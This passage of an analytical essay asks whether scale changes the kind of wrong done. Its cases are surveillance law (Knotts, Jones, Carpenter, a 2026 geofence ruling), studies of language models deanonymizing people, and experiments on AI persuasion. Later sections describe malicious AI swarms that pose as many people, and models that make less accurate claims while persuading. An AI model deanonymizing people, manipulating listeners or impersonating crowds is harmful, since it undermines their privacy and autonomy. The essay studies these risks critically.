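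Some of Ohm's reasons support this better than others. He points out that people may care more about preventing a small harm to a million users out of a billion than to ten out of ten thousand, although the rate of injury is the same. But a fixed penalty per victim already makes the total 100,000 times as large in the first case. His better reason is that size brings further power, especially in AI, and lets a platform ignore local regulators. Multiplying a penalty by the number of victims can also make it too large. At $10,000 a victim, the bank programmer would owe a billion dollars for stealing $6,000. Ohm's proposal for steeper penalties is also compatible with scale making only a difference of degree, since a harm can grow faster than the number of users and still be the same type of harm.

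McKenna and Hartzog's clearest example of scale making a difference in kind is herd immunity, which no individual can have. It exists only when enough people are immune that a disease can no longer spread through the population. If one infected person would otherwise infect four others, the threshold is 75% immunity, because each case then leads to only one more on average. McKenna and Hartzog say that reaching 80% of the threshold does not achieve 80% of herd immunity. This is true of stopping the spread, but immunity below the threshold still slows it. When 60% of people are immune, which is 80% of the threshold, each case leads to 1.6 others instead of four. Even their clearest example is therefore partly a matter of degree, since protection increases gradually up to the point where the disease can no longer spread.

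They describe four ways scale can be different, but don't claim that the list is complete or that its items are entirely separate.

1. **The activity affects different people.** One customer's browsing history tells a company about that customer. With enough histories, the company can make predictions about anyone who resembles its customers, including people who never gave it any data.
2. **New problems emerge.** When too few people are vaccinated against Covid, more of them catch the existing virus. It also has more opportunities to mutate, and new variants can infect even the vaccinated. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a similar claim about arbitrary decisions once a single algorithm makes them everywhere.
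3. **Original assumptions fail.** Privacy law assumes that people can decide for themselves whether to let a company use their data. This is reasonable for one company. With thousands of notices to read, people can't choose meaningfully even about one of them.
4. **Different remedies work.** Early electric cars were so quiet that pedestrians didn't hear them coming. Regulators could have put up warning signs, but they required the cars to make an artificial engine noise. This makes sense only if there are enough such cars for people to learn what the noise means.

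Some cases are hard to classify. McKenna and Hartzog acknowledge that the large number of privacy notices could be a case of scale as more, in which the burden of each choice adds up. They also use scale as more to describe how online platforms receive so many copyright complaints that they handle them automatically, with software that blocks some lawful videos. But blocking a lawful video is a different type of harm from the burden of reading a complaint, so by their own definition this case seems to belong in the other category.

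### Three ways to get it wrong

McKenna and Hartzog think lawmakers who see only an increase make three kinds of mistake. They call one recognition failure, in which lawmakers miss a harm because each instance is trivial. Their example is dark patterns, the design tricks that make it hard to cancel a subscription or refuse tracking. A lawmaker can multiply a minute's annoyance by the number of users and still overlook that people may come to distrust websites in general.

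In a framing failure, lawmakers stick with their first description of a problem. Privacy law mostly treats a violation as an injury to the person whose data a company used, so it does little for someone who can't get a loan because of a prediction drawn from other people's data. The mistake can also send a problem to the wrong agency. Financial regulators deal with cryptocurrency because it looks like a financial product, but they are not responsible for the environmental damage from the computers that produce it.

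Intervention failure means choosing the wrong regulator or acting at the wrong time. The usual difficulty is that nobody knows a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are clear, people depend on it too much to give it up. McKenna and Hartzog conclude that lawmakers should lean towards precaution and then review their rules periodically.

But they don't treat scale as always a reason to regulate more. A practice can be dangerous because it is unusual, and stop being dangerous once everyone is used to it. If all cars were electric, most pedestrians would stop relying on their ears and look before crossing. The artificial noise might then become unnecessary for them, though blind pedestrians would still need it. This somewhat weakens the argument for precaution. If nobody can predict the effects of scale, an early rule may prevent a serious harm, or it may target a problem that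 would have gone away without it.

### Has the wrong changed, or only the remedy?

The item about remedies fits awkwardly with the rest of the framework. McKenna and Hartzog say that "different" refers to the effects of an activity and that a different legal response doesn't prove a different type of effect. Yet they count a change in the workable remedies as one of the ways scale is different. For example, they point out that lawsuits over individual deceptions seem futile when machines produce misinformation automatically. That could be true even if each false story misled its readers as before and the only new difficulty was the number of cases.

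Another of their examples shows that the remedy can change while the wrong stays the same. American courts generally refuse compensation for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage, usually on the grounds that liability would otherwise become unmanageable. So a contractor whose carelessness closes a bridge may owe nothing to the hundreds of shops that lose trade, even though hurting so many people doesn't make his carelessness less wrong.

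A remedy often stops working because the effects of an activity have changed. For example, a customer's right to delete her own data doesn't help a stranger the company makes predictions about, because the activity now affects different people, a change already on the list. Losing a remedy can also be an effect in itself, if people who could once have got compensation no longer can.

The bank programmer steals half a cent at a time because no customer will complain about so small a loss, let alone go to court. A class action, in which many victims sue together, could recover the $6,000, but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing. He plans on his victims having no practical remedy, and that makes his theft worse, just as it has always been worse to pick victims who can't fight back. A company that harms more people than the courts can deal with, without having planned it that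 way, has created a need for new rules, but it hasn't committed a different kind of wrong merely because the old remedy no longer works.

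## Is surveillance a different act once watching everyone is cheap?

A police officer may follow someone along a public street and write down where he goes, as any member of the public may. Officers rarely used to do this for long, because secretly following one person day and night takes a team. Tracking has since become cheap, and for about forty years American judges have had to decide whether a long series of permissible observations can add up to something that police may not do without a warrant. They have changed their minds over that time about what makes the difference. The US Supreme Court gave the latest answer in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, where Justice Elena Kagan also reviewed the main earlier cases.

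### Public facts that were hard to find

In 1989 the US Supreme Court refused to order the FBI to release the criminal record of a businessman, Charles Medico. A television journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press wanted the record because of reports that his family's company had ties to organised crime and had won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so Medico had no privacy in them to lose. The justices saw a vast difference between records that someone could assemble by visiting courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. Medico had been protected by practical obscurity, which information has when it is not secret but takes effort to find or combine.

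This ruling protected Medico from reporters and neighbours but not from the police, since the FBI already had the summary. Still, it established that a collection of public facts can be more private than any one of them.

Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger later based a general account of surveillance on obscurity. In a 2015 article that McKenna and Hartzog quote, they described obscurity in terms of the difficulty of "finding or understanding information". Either can become easier without the other. A police force with a year of recordings from a thousand cameras has found a great deal, but it understands almost none of it until somebody watches the recordings. Satellite tracking and mobile phones mainly made information easier to find, and AI is now making it easier to understand.

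### Beepers, satellites and phones

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search. Since 1967 judges have counted an intrusion as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The amendment doesn't limit police conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure, so officers can do it to anyone without needing a reason. Most of the legal argument has therefore been about what counts as a search.

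In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and used it to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The justices held that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on the public roads. The defendant warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen around the clock, and the justices replied that different constitutional principles might apply if that ever became possible.

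In the case that became *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS device to a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom they suspected of dealing cocaine, and tracked it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices called this a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a trespass on Jones's property. Five, including one from the first group, thought that tracking someone for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though he had driven on public roads.

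Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, said that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. He joked that an eighteenth-century equivalent would have needed a very tiny constable hiding in the suspect's coach. He thought short-term tracking was acceptable. He did not say exactly when tracking became too long, but he said the police had surely crossed the line before the end of the fourth week.

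The appeal court in the same case had already reasoned that many lawful observations can together amount to a search, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. Its judges argued that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but there was practically no chance that anyone would see all of them for a month. They also argued that a pattern of journeys reveals things that no single journey does. For example, an observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but much more if she goes to a shop for baby supplies a few weeks later.

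In the second argument, the harm comes from connecting observations, not from adding up small harms. Glover could count the bandits' beans, but neither of the woman's two journeys reveals even part of the fact that she is pregnant. An observer learns it only by connecting them, and she may have told nobody. This is a new type of effect, and it also gives a new reason why the act is wrong. Noting a passing car doesn't intrude on the driver's private life, but compiling a month of her movements may intrude on it as much as reading her diary would.

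*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the reasoning to mobile phones. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to, which gave an average of 101 locations a day. One phone company handed over 127 days of records, and another received an order for seven. The justices held by five votes to four that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining fewer would be. They noted that people leave their cars behind but carry their phones into homes and doctors' surgeries. The records also let police look back at past movements, so they no longer had to choose in advance whom to follow.

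### Where is the line?

The law professor Orin Kerr criticised the mosaic theory in 2012. Judges normally take police conduct one step at a time and ask whether each step is a search. Under the mosaic theory, an officer who tracks a car is not searching at first, but the tracking becomes a search at some later point even though he has done nothing new. Kerr asked how long that takes, which methods of surveillance count, and whether judges should combine a few days of GPS tracking with a few days of something else. An officer needs the answers before he starts, to know whether to apply for a warrant. Legal scholars found the question hard. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) reports that more than a dozen of them entered a contest to derive a rule from the *Jones* opinions.

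Kerr had argued, in his theory of "equilibrium-adjustment", that judges do and should tighten the rules on the police when an invention gives them much more power, and loosen those rules when it helps criminals. He could therefore accept that cheap tracking needs a new rule while rejecting this one as unworkable.

One reply is to choose a number. The seven days in *Carpenter* are arbitrary, but so is a speed limit, which is useful even though driving one mile an hour over it is hardly more dangerous. However, legislators can choose a round number for convenience, while people expect judges to give reasons, and it is hard to think of a reason why the seventh day matters more than the sixth.

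Bankston and Soltani, a lawyer and a technologist, examined whether the cost of tracking could make surveillance a different act. They calculated what federal agents would spend per hour to follow a suspect by different methods, valuing an agent's time at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 |
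| One car with a beeper | $113 | $105 |
| One car with a device that imitates a phone mast | $105 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

A beeper reduces the number of agents needed from five to two, but those two still have to drive after the suspect. With GPS, agents only have to fit the device and remove it. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. This fits the two decisions. Following a car covertly costs about 2.5 times as much without a beeper as with one, and the justices allowed the beeper in *Knotts*. Over 28 days, a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS. The rule also doesn't depend on what people believe about surveillance, which Kerr had called a poor basis for law because hardly anyone knows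 how common surveillance is.

The authors admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of duration. On their figures, a beeper costs $200 to fit and remove plus $105 an hour, whereas a GPS device costs $240 for anything up to a month. GPS therefore becomes ten times cheaper only after about 21 hours, so an officer who tracks a car for an afternoon would stay within the rule. And because they compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, three successive inventions, each five times cheaper than the last, would make tracking 125 times cheaper without breaking the rule. A judge could avoid this by comparing costs with those at an earlier date, but the result would then depend heavily on which date the judge chose.

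A more basic difficulty is explaining why the cost of surveillance should affect whether it is wrong. Following Jones with five cars for 28 days would have cost $184,800, and the GPS device cost $240. The police would have learned the same things about where he drove either way. Yet Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the trespass opinion, noted that earlier cases suggested the five cars would have been lawful. If surveillance is wrong because of what the police learn about Jones, both methods should be equally wrong.

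Cheaper tracking does little to change what the police do to Jones, but it removes a check on whom else they watch. A police force that has to spend $184,800 on following someone will want strong grounds for suspecting him, but it can spend $240 on a hunch. It could also track 770 people for the price of one five-car operation.

The law professor Harry Surden calls such checks structural privacy rights and thinks lawmakers should replace them with legal ones when technology removes them. A warrant requirement is one such replacement, since an officer must take the time to apply and give reasons. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose a more direct one, a limit on how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. This would make surveillance scarce again, so the police would have to save their searches for the cases that mattered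 most. It would also work without a theory of when a mosaic of observations is complete.

### Everyone near the bank

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had come from the corner of a nearby church and seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but they had no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. The data came from Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

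Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The police picked out nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, near the bank and elsewhere. It then named three users, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that the officers had originally wanted the further data and the names for all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine had made trips to homes, a school and a hospital during the two hours.

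The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was a search, and that there is no minimum. Justice Kagan wrote that even a short record can show someone visiting a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. Her more important argument was that the police had picked their two hours out of a database that covered everything. She called this database "a virtual panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Being able to choose the most useful two hours makes such a database more convenient for the police without limiting their power.

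She also used a version of Kerr's objection against the side that wanted a threshold. If six hours of records were available without a warrant, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.? Would the limit double if federal and state police were both investigating? So when police demand phone location records, the test is now how much they could have seen, rather than the amount of data about one person, which had seemed decisive in *Jones*.

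Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but only because he thought the data was Chatrie's property. He asked why tracking someone digitally for two hours is a search when having an officer tail him for two hours is not. On Kagan's reasoning, the difference is that the officer has to decide to follow a person before anything has happened. Nobody had any reason to follow Chatrie on the day of the robbery, and afterwards no amount of money would have let the police go back and do it. Comparing the hourly cost of the two methods misses this difference, because to get the same information from human observers, the police would have needed to follow everyone who might later turn out to have been near a crime.

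Location History was only partly new, because witnesses and security cameras also tell police about the past, and there were both in Midlothian. But witnesses see little and forget much of it, and a camera covers one place, whereas Location History recorded people's whole journeys before anyone asked for them.

Alito, who had argued from cost in *Jones*, dissented. He still thought that long tracking differs from short tracking, and that two hours was "surely" short. He agreed that a threshold raises awkward questions but said the majority had only replaced them with others. Under a 1976 ruling, police still don't need a warrant to get a person's bank records, although these can show which doctors the person pays and which churches the person supports. Alito asked whether police now need one for a list of that person's Amazon purchases or Google searches.

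He was right that the problem of drawing lines has only moved, but the new line is easier for the police to apply. They know before they ask whether they want location data or bank records, but they can't know in advance how many hours of tracking will turn a collection of journeys into a mosaic.

The decision may change less in practice than its language suggests. The police in Midlothian already had a warrant, and the justices left it to a lower court to decide whether that warrant was good enough. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, so having to apply for one evidently did little to restrain police. Google itself did more to limit these searches in July 2025, when it began to store Location History on users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A company can therefore restore obscurity by designing its systems to do so.

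Kagan ended by saying that an existing principle covered the new database. On her account, then, cheap tracking needed a new rule but no new moral principle.

### When reading becomes cheap

None of these cases depended on AI. A detective can review two hours of location data on a map in a few minutes, and Bankston and Soltani left the cost of reviewing the data out of their calculations. But much of what people leave behind, such as messages, forum posts, photographs and recorded conversations, is harder to review. Somebody has to go through it and remember enough to connect a remark about a broken lift with one made a year earlier about the view from a kitchen window. For most of history, there were too few people to do this for more than a few targets.

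In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave several language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer traits such as age, occupation and home town. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers had worked out the right answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the result shows that a model can do what a patient person could do, but far more cheaply.

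More recent experiments have tried to identify people. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without the scientists' names. The models linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which was sometimes enough to identify the scientist. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests with known answers, including one that matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to their owners' LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, their system found up to 68% of the true matches, depending on the test, while the best method without language models found almost none.

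The people in the Hacker News test had publicly linked their two accounts, so they had probably been less careful than someone with a reason to hide. One wrong match in ten is also a serious error rate for a government. If it made a million matches, it would suspect 100,000 people of writing what somebody else wrote.

Even so, the results illustrate how a change in cost can alter a whole practice. A determined investigator could always unmask some anonymous writers with a few hours' work, but most people who used a false name online relied on nobody caring enough to spend those hours on them. If the work costs a few dollars, a false name gives much less protection, even to people nobody is particularly interested in.

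### All lawful purposes

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, publicly disputed how the department could use Claude. The department wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not agree to two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

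In a statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can automatically assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

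The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal, and that it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. After Anthropic refused to concede, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic then went to court.

The two sides seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. The department treated existing law as the boundary, so nothing lawful could count as mass surveillance. Amodei objected that this boundary rested on the assumption that nobody could read and connect so many records, a presupposition of the kind Johnson described. The decision on Chatrie's phone did not settle the matter, because it concerned data that police had forced a company to hand over, not data that an agency buys.

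The department also had a reasonable point about who should decide. Even if the law is out of date, that doesn't mean a supplier should correct it through a contract, and another supplier might have worse views than Anthropic's. But this doesn't settle whether assembling the records would be wrong.

### Lawful observations and secret policemen

Many lawful observations can together reveal what none of them reveals alone. This mosaic argument is a good answer to people who think that only the amount of surveillance has changed. They can point out that each observation is still lawful, and may ask what wrong an official does by looking up everyone's address, car and political donations if he may look up one person's. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) adds another answer, arguing that by ignoring encroachments too small to matter, such as those from doorbell cameras and smart glasses, the law helps people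 get used to being watched. Judges then look to social norms to decide what counts as a violation. If that is right, the lawfulness of each small observation is partly a product of the earlier ones, so it is weak evidence that the total is harmless.

This is also a problem for the reasoning in *Jones*. Alito appealed to society's expectation that police would not, and mostly could not, record every journey someone made. People who have grown up with cheap tracking may have no such expectation. It would be odd to conclude that tracking them is harmless, so upset expectations cannot be all that is wrong with tracking.

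History provides a better argument for the degree-only view. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of some 16 million. It opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited people to report on their friends, all without AI. The results included fear, blackmail and ruined careers, which we can condemn without a new moral theory. A government that did the same with language models would be wrong for the same reasons.

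The Stasi employed about one full-time officer for every 180 East Germans, a ratio that would mean nearly two million officers in the United States today. Even so, it could not follow everybody closely and had to choose its targets. A state that relies on human watchers must also pay them and keep them loyal, and any of them may talk, take bribes or look the other way. A government that used AI would still need some people to run the system and act on what it found, but it would need the cooperation of far fewer.

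This is a new effect of cheap surveillance, though it concerns political power more than privacy. East Germany's government had to employ so many people to watch its citizens. That did not lessen the wrong done to them, but it made the government easier to resist than one that could do the same work with a few hundred people.

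## Is manipulation a different wrong once one system talks to millions?

Persuading large numbers of people one at a time, like secret policing, used to require a large staff. A campaign that wanted to talk to a million voters individually needed thousands of canvassers, and some of them would go off script, lose heart or tell a journalist what the campaign had asked them to say. A language model can now hold those conversations instead. Most attempts to change people's minds are harmless, so it matters which of these conversations would count as manipulation.

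*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons that the listener can weigh, and coercion openly removes the listener's other options, so neither is manipulation. Deception is manipulation that works through a false belief, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by pretending that a parent is about to visit. Nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label openly helps people think, whereas a canteen that puts the salad at eye level relies on customers not noticing.

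On this account, manipulation harms people's autonomy, their capacity to act for reasons they recognise as their own, even when it steers them towards something good for them, though the benefit may occasionally outweigh the harm. The number of people targeted isn't part of the definition. A psychiatrist who advertises to people he suspects of depression, at the hours when they feel worst, manipulates the first of them as much as the ten-thousandth. Susser and colleagues think digital technology makes manipulation much easier, because it records people's weaknesses and adapts to them in real time. But they also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, and that targeted advertising may only intensify what older advertising did.

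Some philosophers deny that manipulation must be hidden. A guilt trip can work on a son who knows what his mother is doing. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar hold that preying on someone's emotions or biases is manipulative even in full view. This disagreement matters for AI because a chatbot that overwhelms its listener with arguments does so openly.

### Effect, reach and engagement

Claims about AI persuasion often mix up three quantities: the effect of one conversation, the number of people the persuader reaches, and the share of those people who read and answer the message.

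Suppose a campaign reaches ten million people and changes the minds of one in a hundred. Those 100,000 people would be enough to decide many elections, but a single canvasser could have persuaded any one of them in the same way on a doorstep. McKenna and Hartzog call this increase in numbers alone "scale as more".

The figure of 100,000 also assumes that the one-point shift is an average over everyone the campaign reaches. If it is instead an average over those who engage, and only one person in fifty does, the campaign changes 2,000 minds. Researchers also usually measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, where an average rise of one point could mean that everyone moved from 30 to 31 and no one switched sides.

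### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which side to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a written message did, and those with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

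Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Generally, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded.

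Those claims also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win a £1,000 prize. The table gives the average shift each group achieved, compared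 with a non-political chat, and the AI systems' lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Within a single conversation, then, AI's superiority looks like a difference in degree, because a slowed-down model persuades about as well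 as a very good debater.

It is less clear whether the fast version is still ordinary persuasion. Its listeners could see every claim but were very bad at telling which were false; whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more, but their data don't show which is right. A longer list may make listeners more likely to find an argument that convinces them, which is how an honest advocate works too. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A persuader who deliberately used that shortcut would be close to manipulating listeners, even on Susser's definition, because listeners wouldn't realise what was changing their minds.

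The 2026 study also tested behaviour. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

These effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed politics rated their views again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave the charity group a new bonus, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people donated.

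### Outside the study

Because the researchers assigned participants to persuaders at random, the experiments are good evidence about which persuader does better with people who have agreed to take part. They can't show how many people would agree to talk to a persuader outside a study. Participants earned about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas voters who get a text from a stranger can delete it in a second. Nobody argued the other side, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. They also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, which a real campaign's staff could do.

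These results change the earlier example. If one in twenty of the ten million people engages, and the average effect on them after several months is 1.9 points, the average effect across everyone the campaign reached is about 0.1 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

Sceptics have made roughly this argument about elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. One reason they give is that mass persuasion is hard for anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* argues that the bottleneck is distribution, since AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to get in front of people.

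The evidence from 2024 is now rather old, and we can learn little about persuasive conversation from an election full of fake videos. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly also use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, and their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. But this only shows that campaigns think the technology is worth using. Testing whether it changes votes would require comparing voters who got the messages with similar voters who didn't.

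Even if the sceptics are right about how much persuasion there is, AI persuasion could still have effects of a kind that individual conversations don't have.

### Arguments that nobody else hears

A politician who promised farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones used to run the risk that a reporter would hear both promises. Opponents can also see posters and broadcasts, so they can answer them. If a campaign holds ten million separate chats, each voter sees only one, and nobody outside the campaign sees them all. Benn and Lazar point out that people might well resist an advertisement if they knew the advertiser was giving someone else a conflicting message.

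A single system could tell millions of people incompatible things with little risk of anyone noticing, which would be new. Canvassers have long persuaded people in private, but thousands of them could hardly have done this, because they would have told each other what they were saying. The result is a loss of public scrutiny that no single conversation causes. That loss doesn't depend on the messages being especially persuasive, and the experiments suggest that tailoring an argument to the listener makes it only slightly more persuasive.

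This may well be a new type of effect. People have relied on political arguments being public enough for someone to check, without needing a rule to require it. Such a rule might now be necessary, for example one that makes campaigns publish the instructions they give their models. That would expose a plan to tell farmers and shoppers different things, though it wouldn't reveal what the model said to each of them.

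An operator can also apply what it learns from one conversation to all the others. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine an AI system that encourages patients to exercise and adjusts its messages based on every patient it has dealt with, which may be more patients than any doctor has met. The 2025 experiments tried something similar, using 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the listener received the one predicted to be most persuasive.

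This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only about 0.6 points to the commercial ones. People seem to learn more slowly. In the 2026 study, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying their old conversations, along with scores and the replies the AI would have given. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance.

Campaigns have always tested slogans and rewritten their canvassers' scripts, so pooled learning is mostly a difference of degree. But it complicates the question of intent. Selecting replies by their predicted effect made the open-source models' claims slightly less accurate, although nobody had asked for lies. An operator who selects whatever works may spread falsehoods without choosing them or knowing which claims are false, which is closer to recklessness than to lying. Recklessness is also an old wrong, but a definition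 of manipulation that requires intent doesn't easily cover it.

### Invented crowds

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI systems that pose as many different people. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they say, adapt to responses in real time, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted much the same thing at much the same time, whereas a well-made swarm would look like many strangers who happened to agree.

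Such a swarm could influence people who find none of its arguments convincing, because people also form opinions by looking at what others seem to think. Thousands of fake accounts together misrepresent the views of a whole community, whereas a single account misrepresents one person.

Agreement is good evidence only if people have reached their opinions independently. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one of them writes all 101 opinions, the majority will be right 60% of the time at best, and much less often if the writer wants to mislead. Someone reading the opinions can't tell which case they are looking at.

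A single lie can't produce this effect, so in that respect an invented crowd is different in kind. It does the same damage as the forged comments on net neutrality, which made it pointless to count opinions. But invented crowds are not new. Theatres used to pay people to applaud, and political movements have hired demonstrators. They are also wrong for the old reason that they deceive people. AI would make them cheaper and much harder to spot.

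It is uncertain how much difference this would make. When the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to learn from their mistakes. But it fits the sceptics' view equally well. If the trouble was that few people paid attention, cheaper accounts may not help. Schroeder and colleagues also say that the harms would depend heavily on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

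Machine-written posts may also do harm by taking up space. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that if these posts fill up feeds, both readers and ranking algorithms may rely more on signs of trustworthiness such as follower counts, verification badges and fame. Celebrities and politicians would keep their audiences, but ordinary people would lose theirs, and some would have to convince others that they were human. Spam does similar harm when it causes someone to miss a hospital reminder. Ordinary people could lose their audiences even if every machine-written post were true and none of them persuaded anyone. The change might also do some good if readers went back to news organisations that answer for what they publish. Platforms also have a reason to prevent the worst of it, because they lose money when people leave.

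So far, there is only weak evidence that people will protect themselves by learning to distrust what they read online, as sceptics sometimes argue. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Even if people did become more suspicious, they couldn't easily distrust only the fake strangers, so ordinary people would also find it harder to be heard and believed.

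### Weak on each person, dependable across a population

Benn and Lazar accept much of the sceptical case. They write about what they call automated influence, the use of AI to collect people's data and shape their behaviour through targeted advertisements, recommendations and search results. They believe its effect on any one person is usually small. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* likewise draws on evidence about targeted advertising to reject the claim that people have little or no control over such influence. But an influence with a low chance of changing any one person's behaviour can still shift a large group's behaviour by a percentage point or two. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation".

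The total effect of manipulating many people can be predictable even when the effect on each person is not. If each of ten million people has an independent one percent chance of changing their mind, the expected total is 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 315, so the total will almost certainly fall between 99,000 and 101,000. A real campaign's forecast would be much rougher, because the operator wouldn't know the one percent so precisely and people influence one another. Even so, the operator can plan around the total, though the attempt would be unlikely to work on any one voter.

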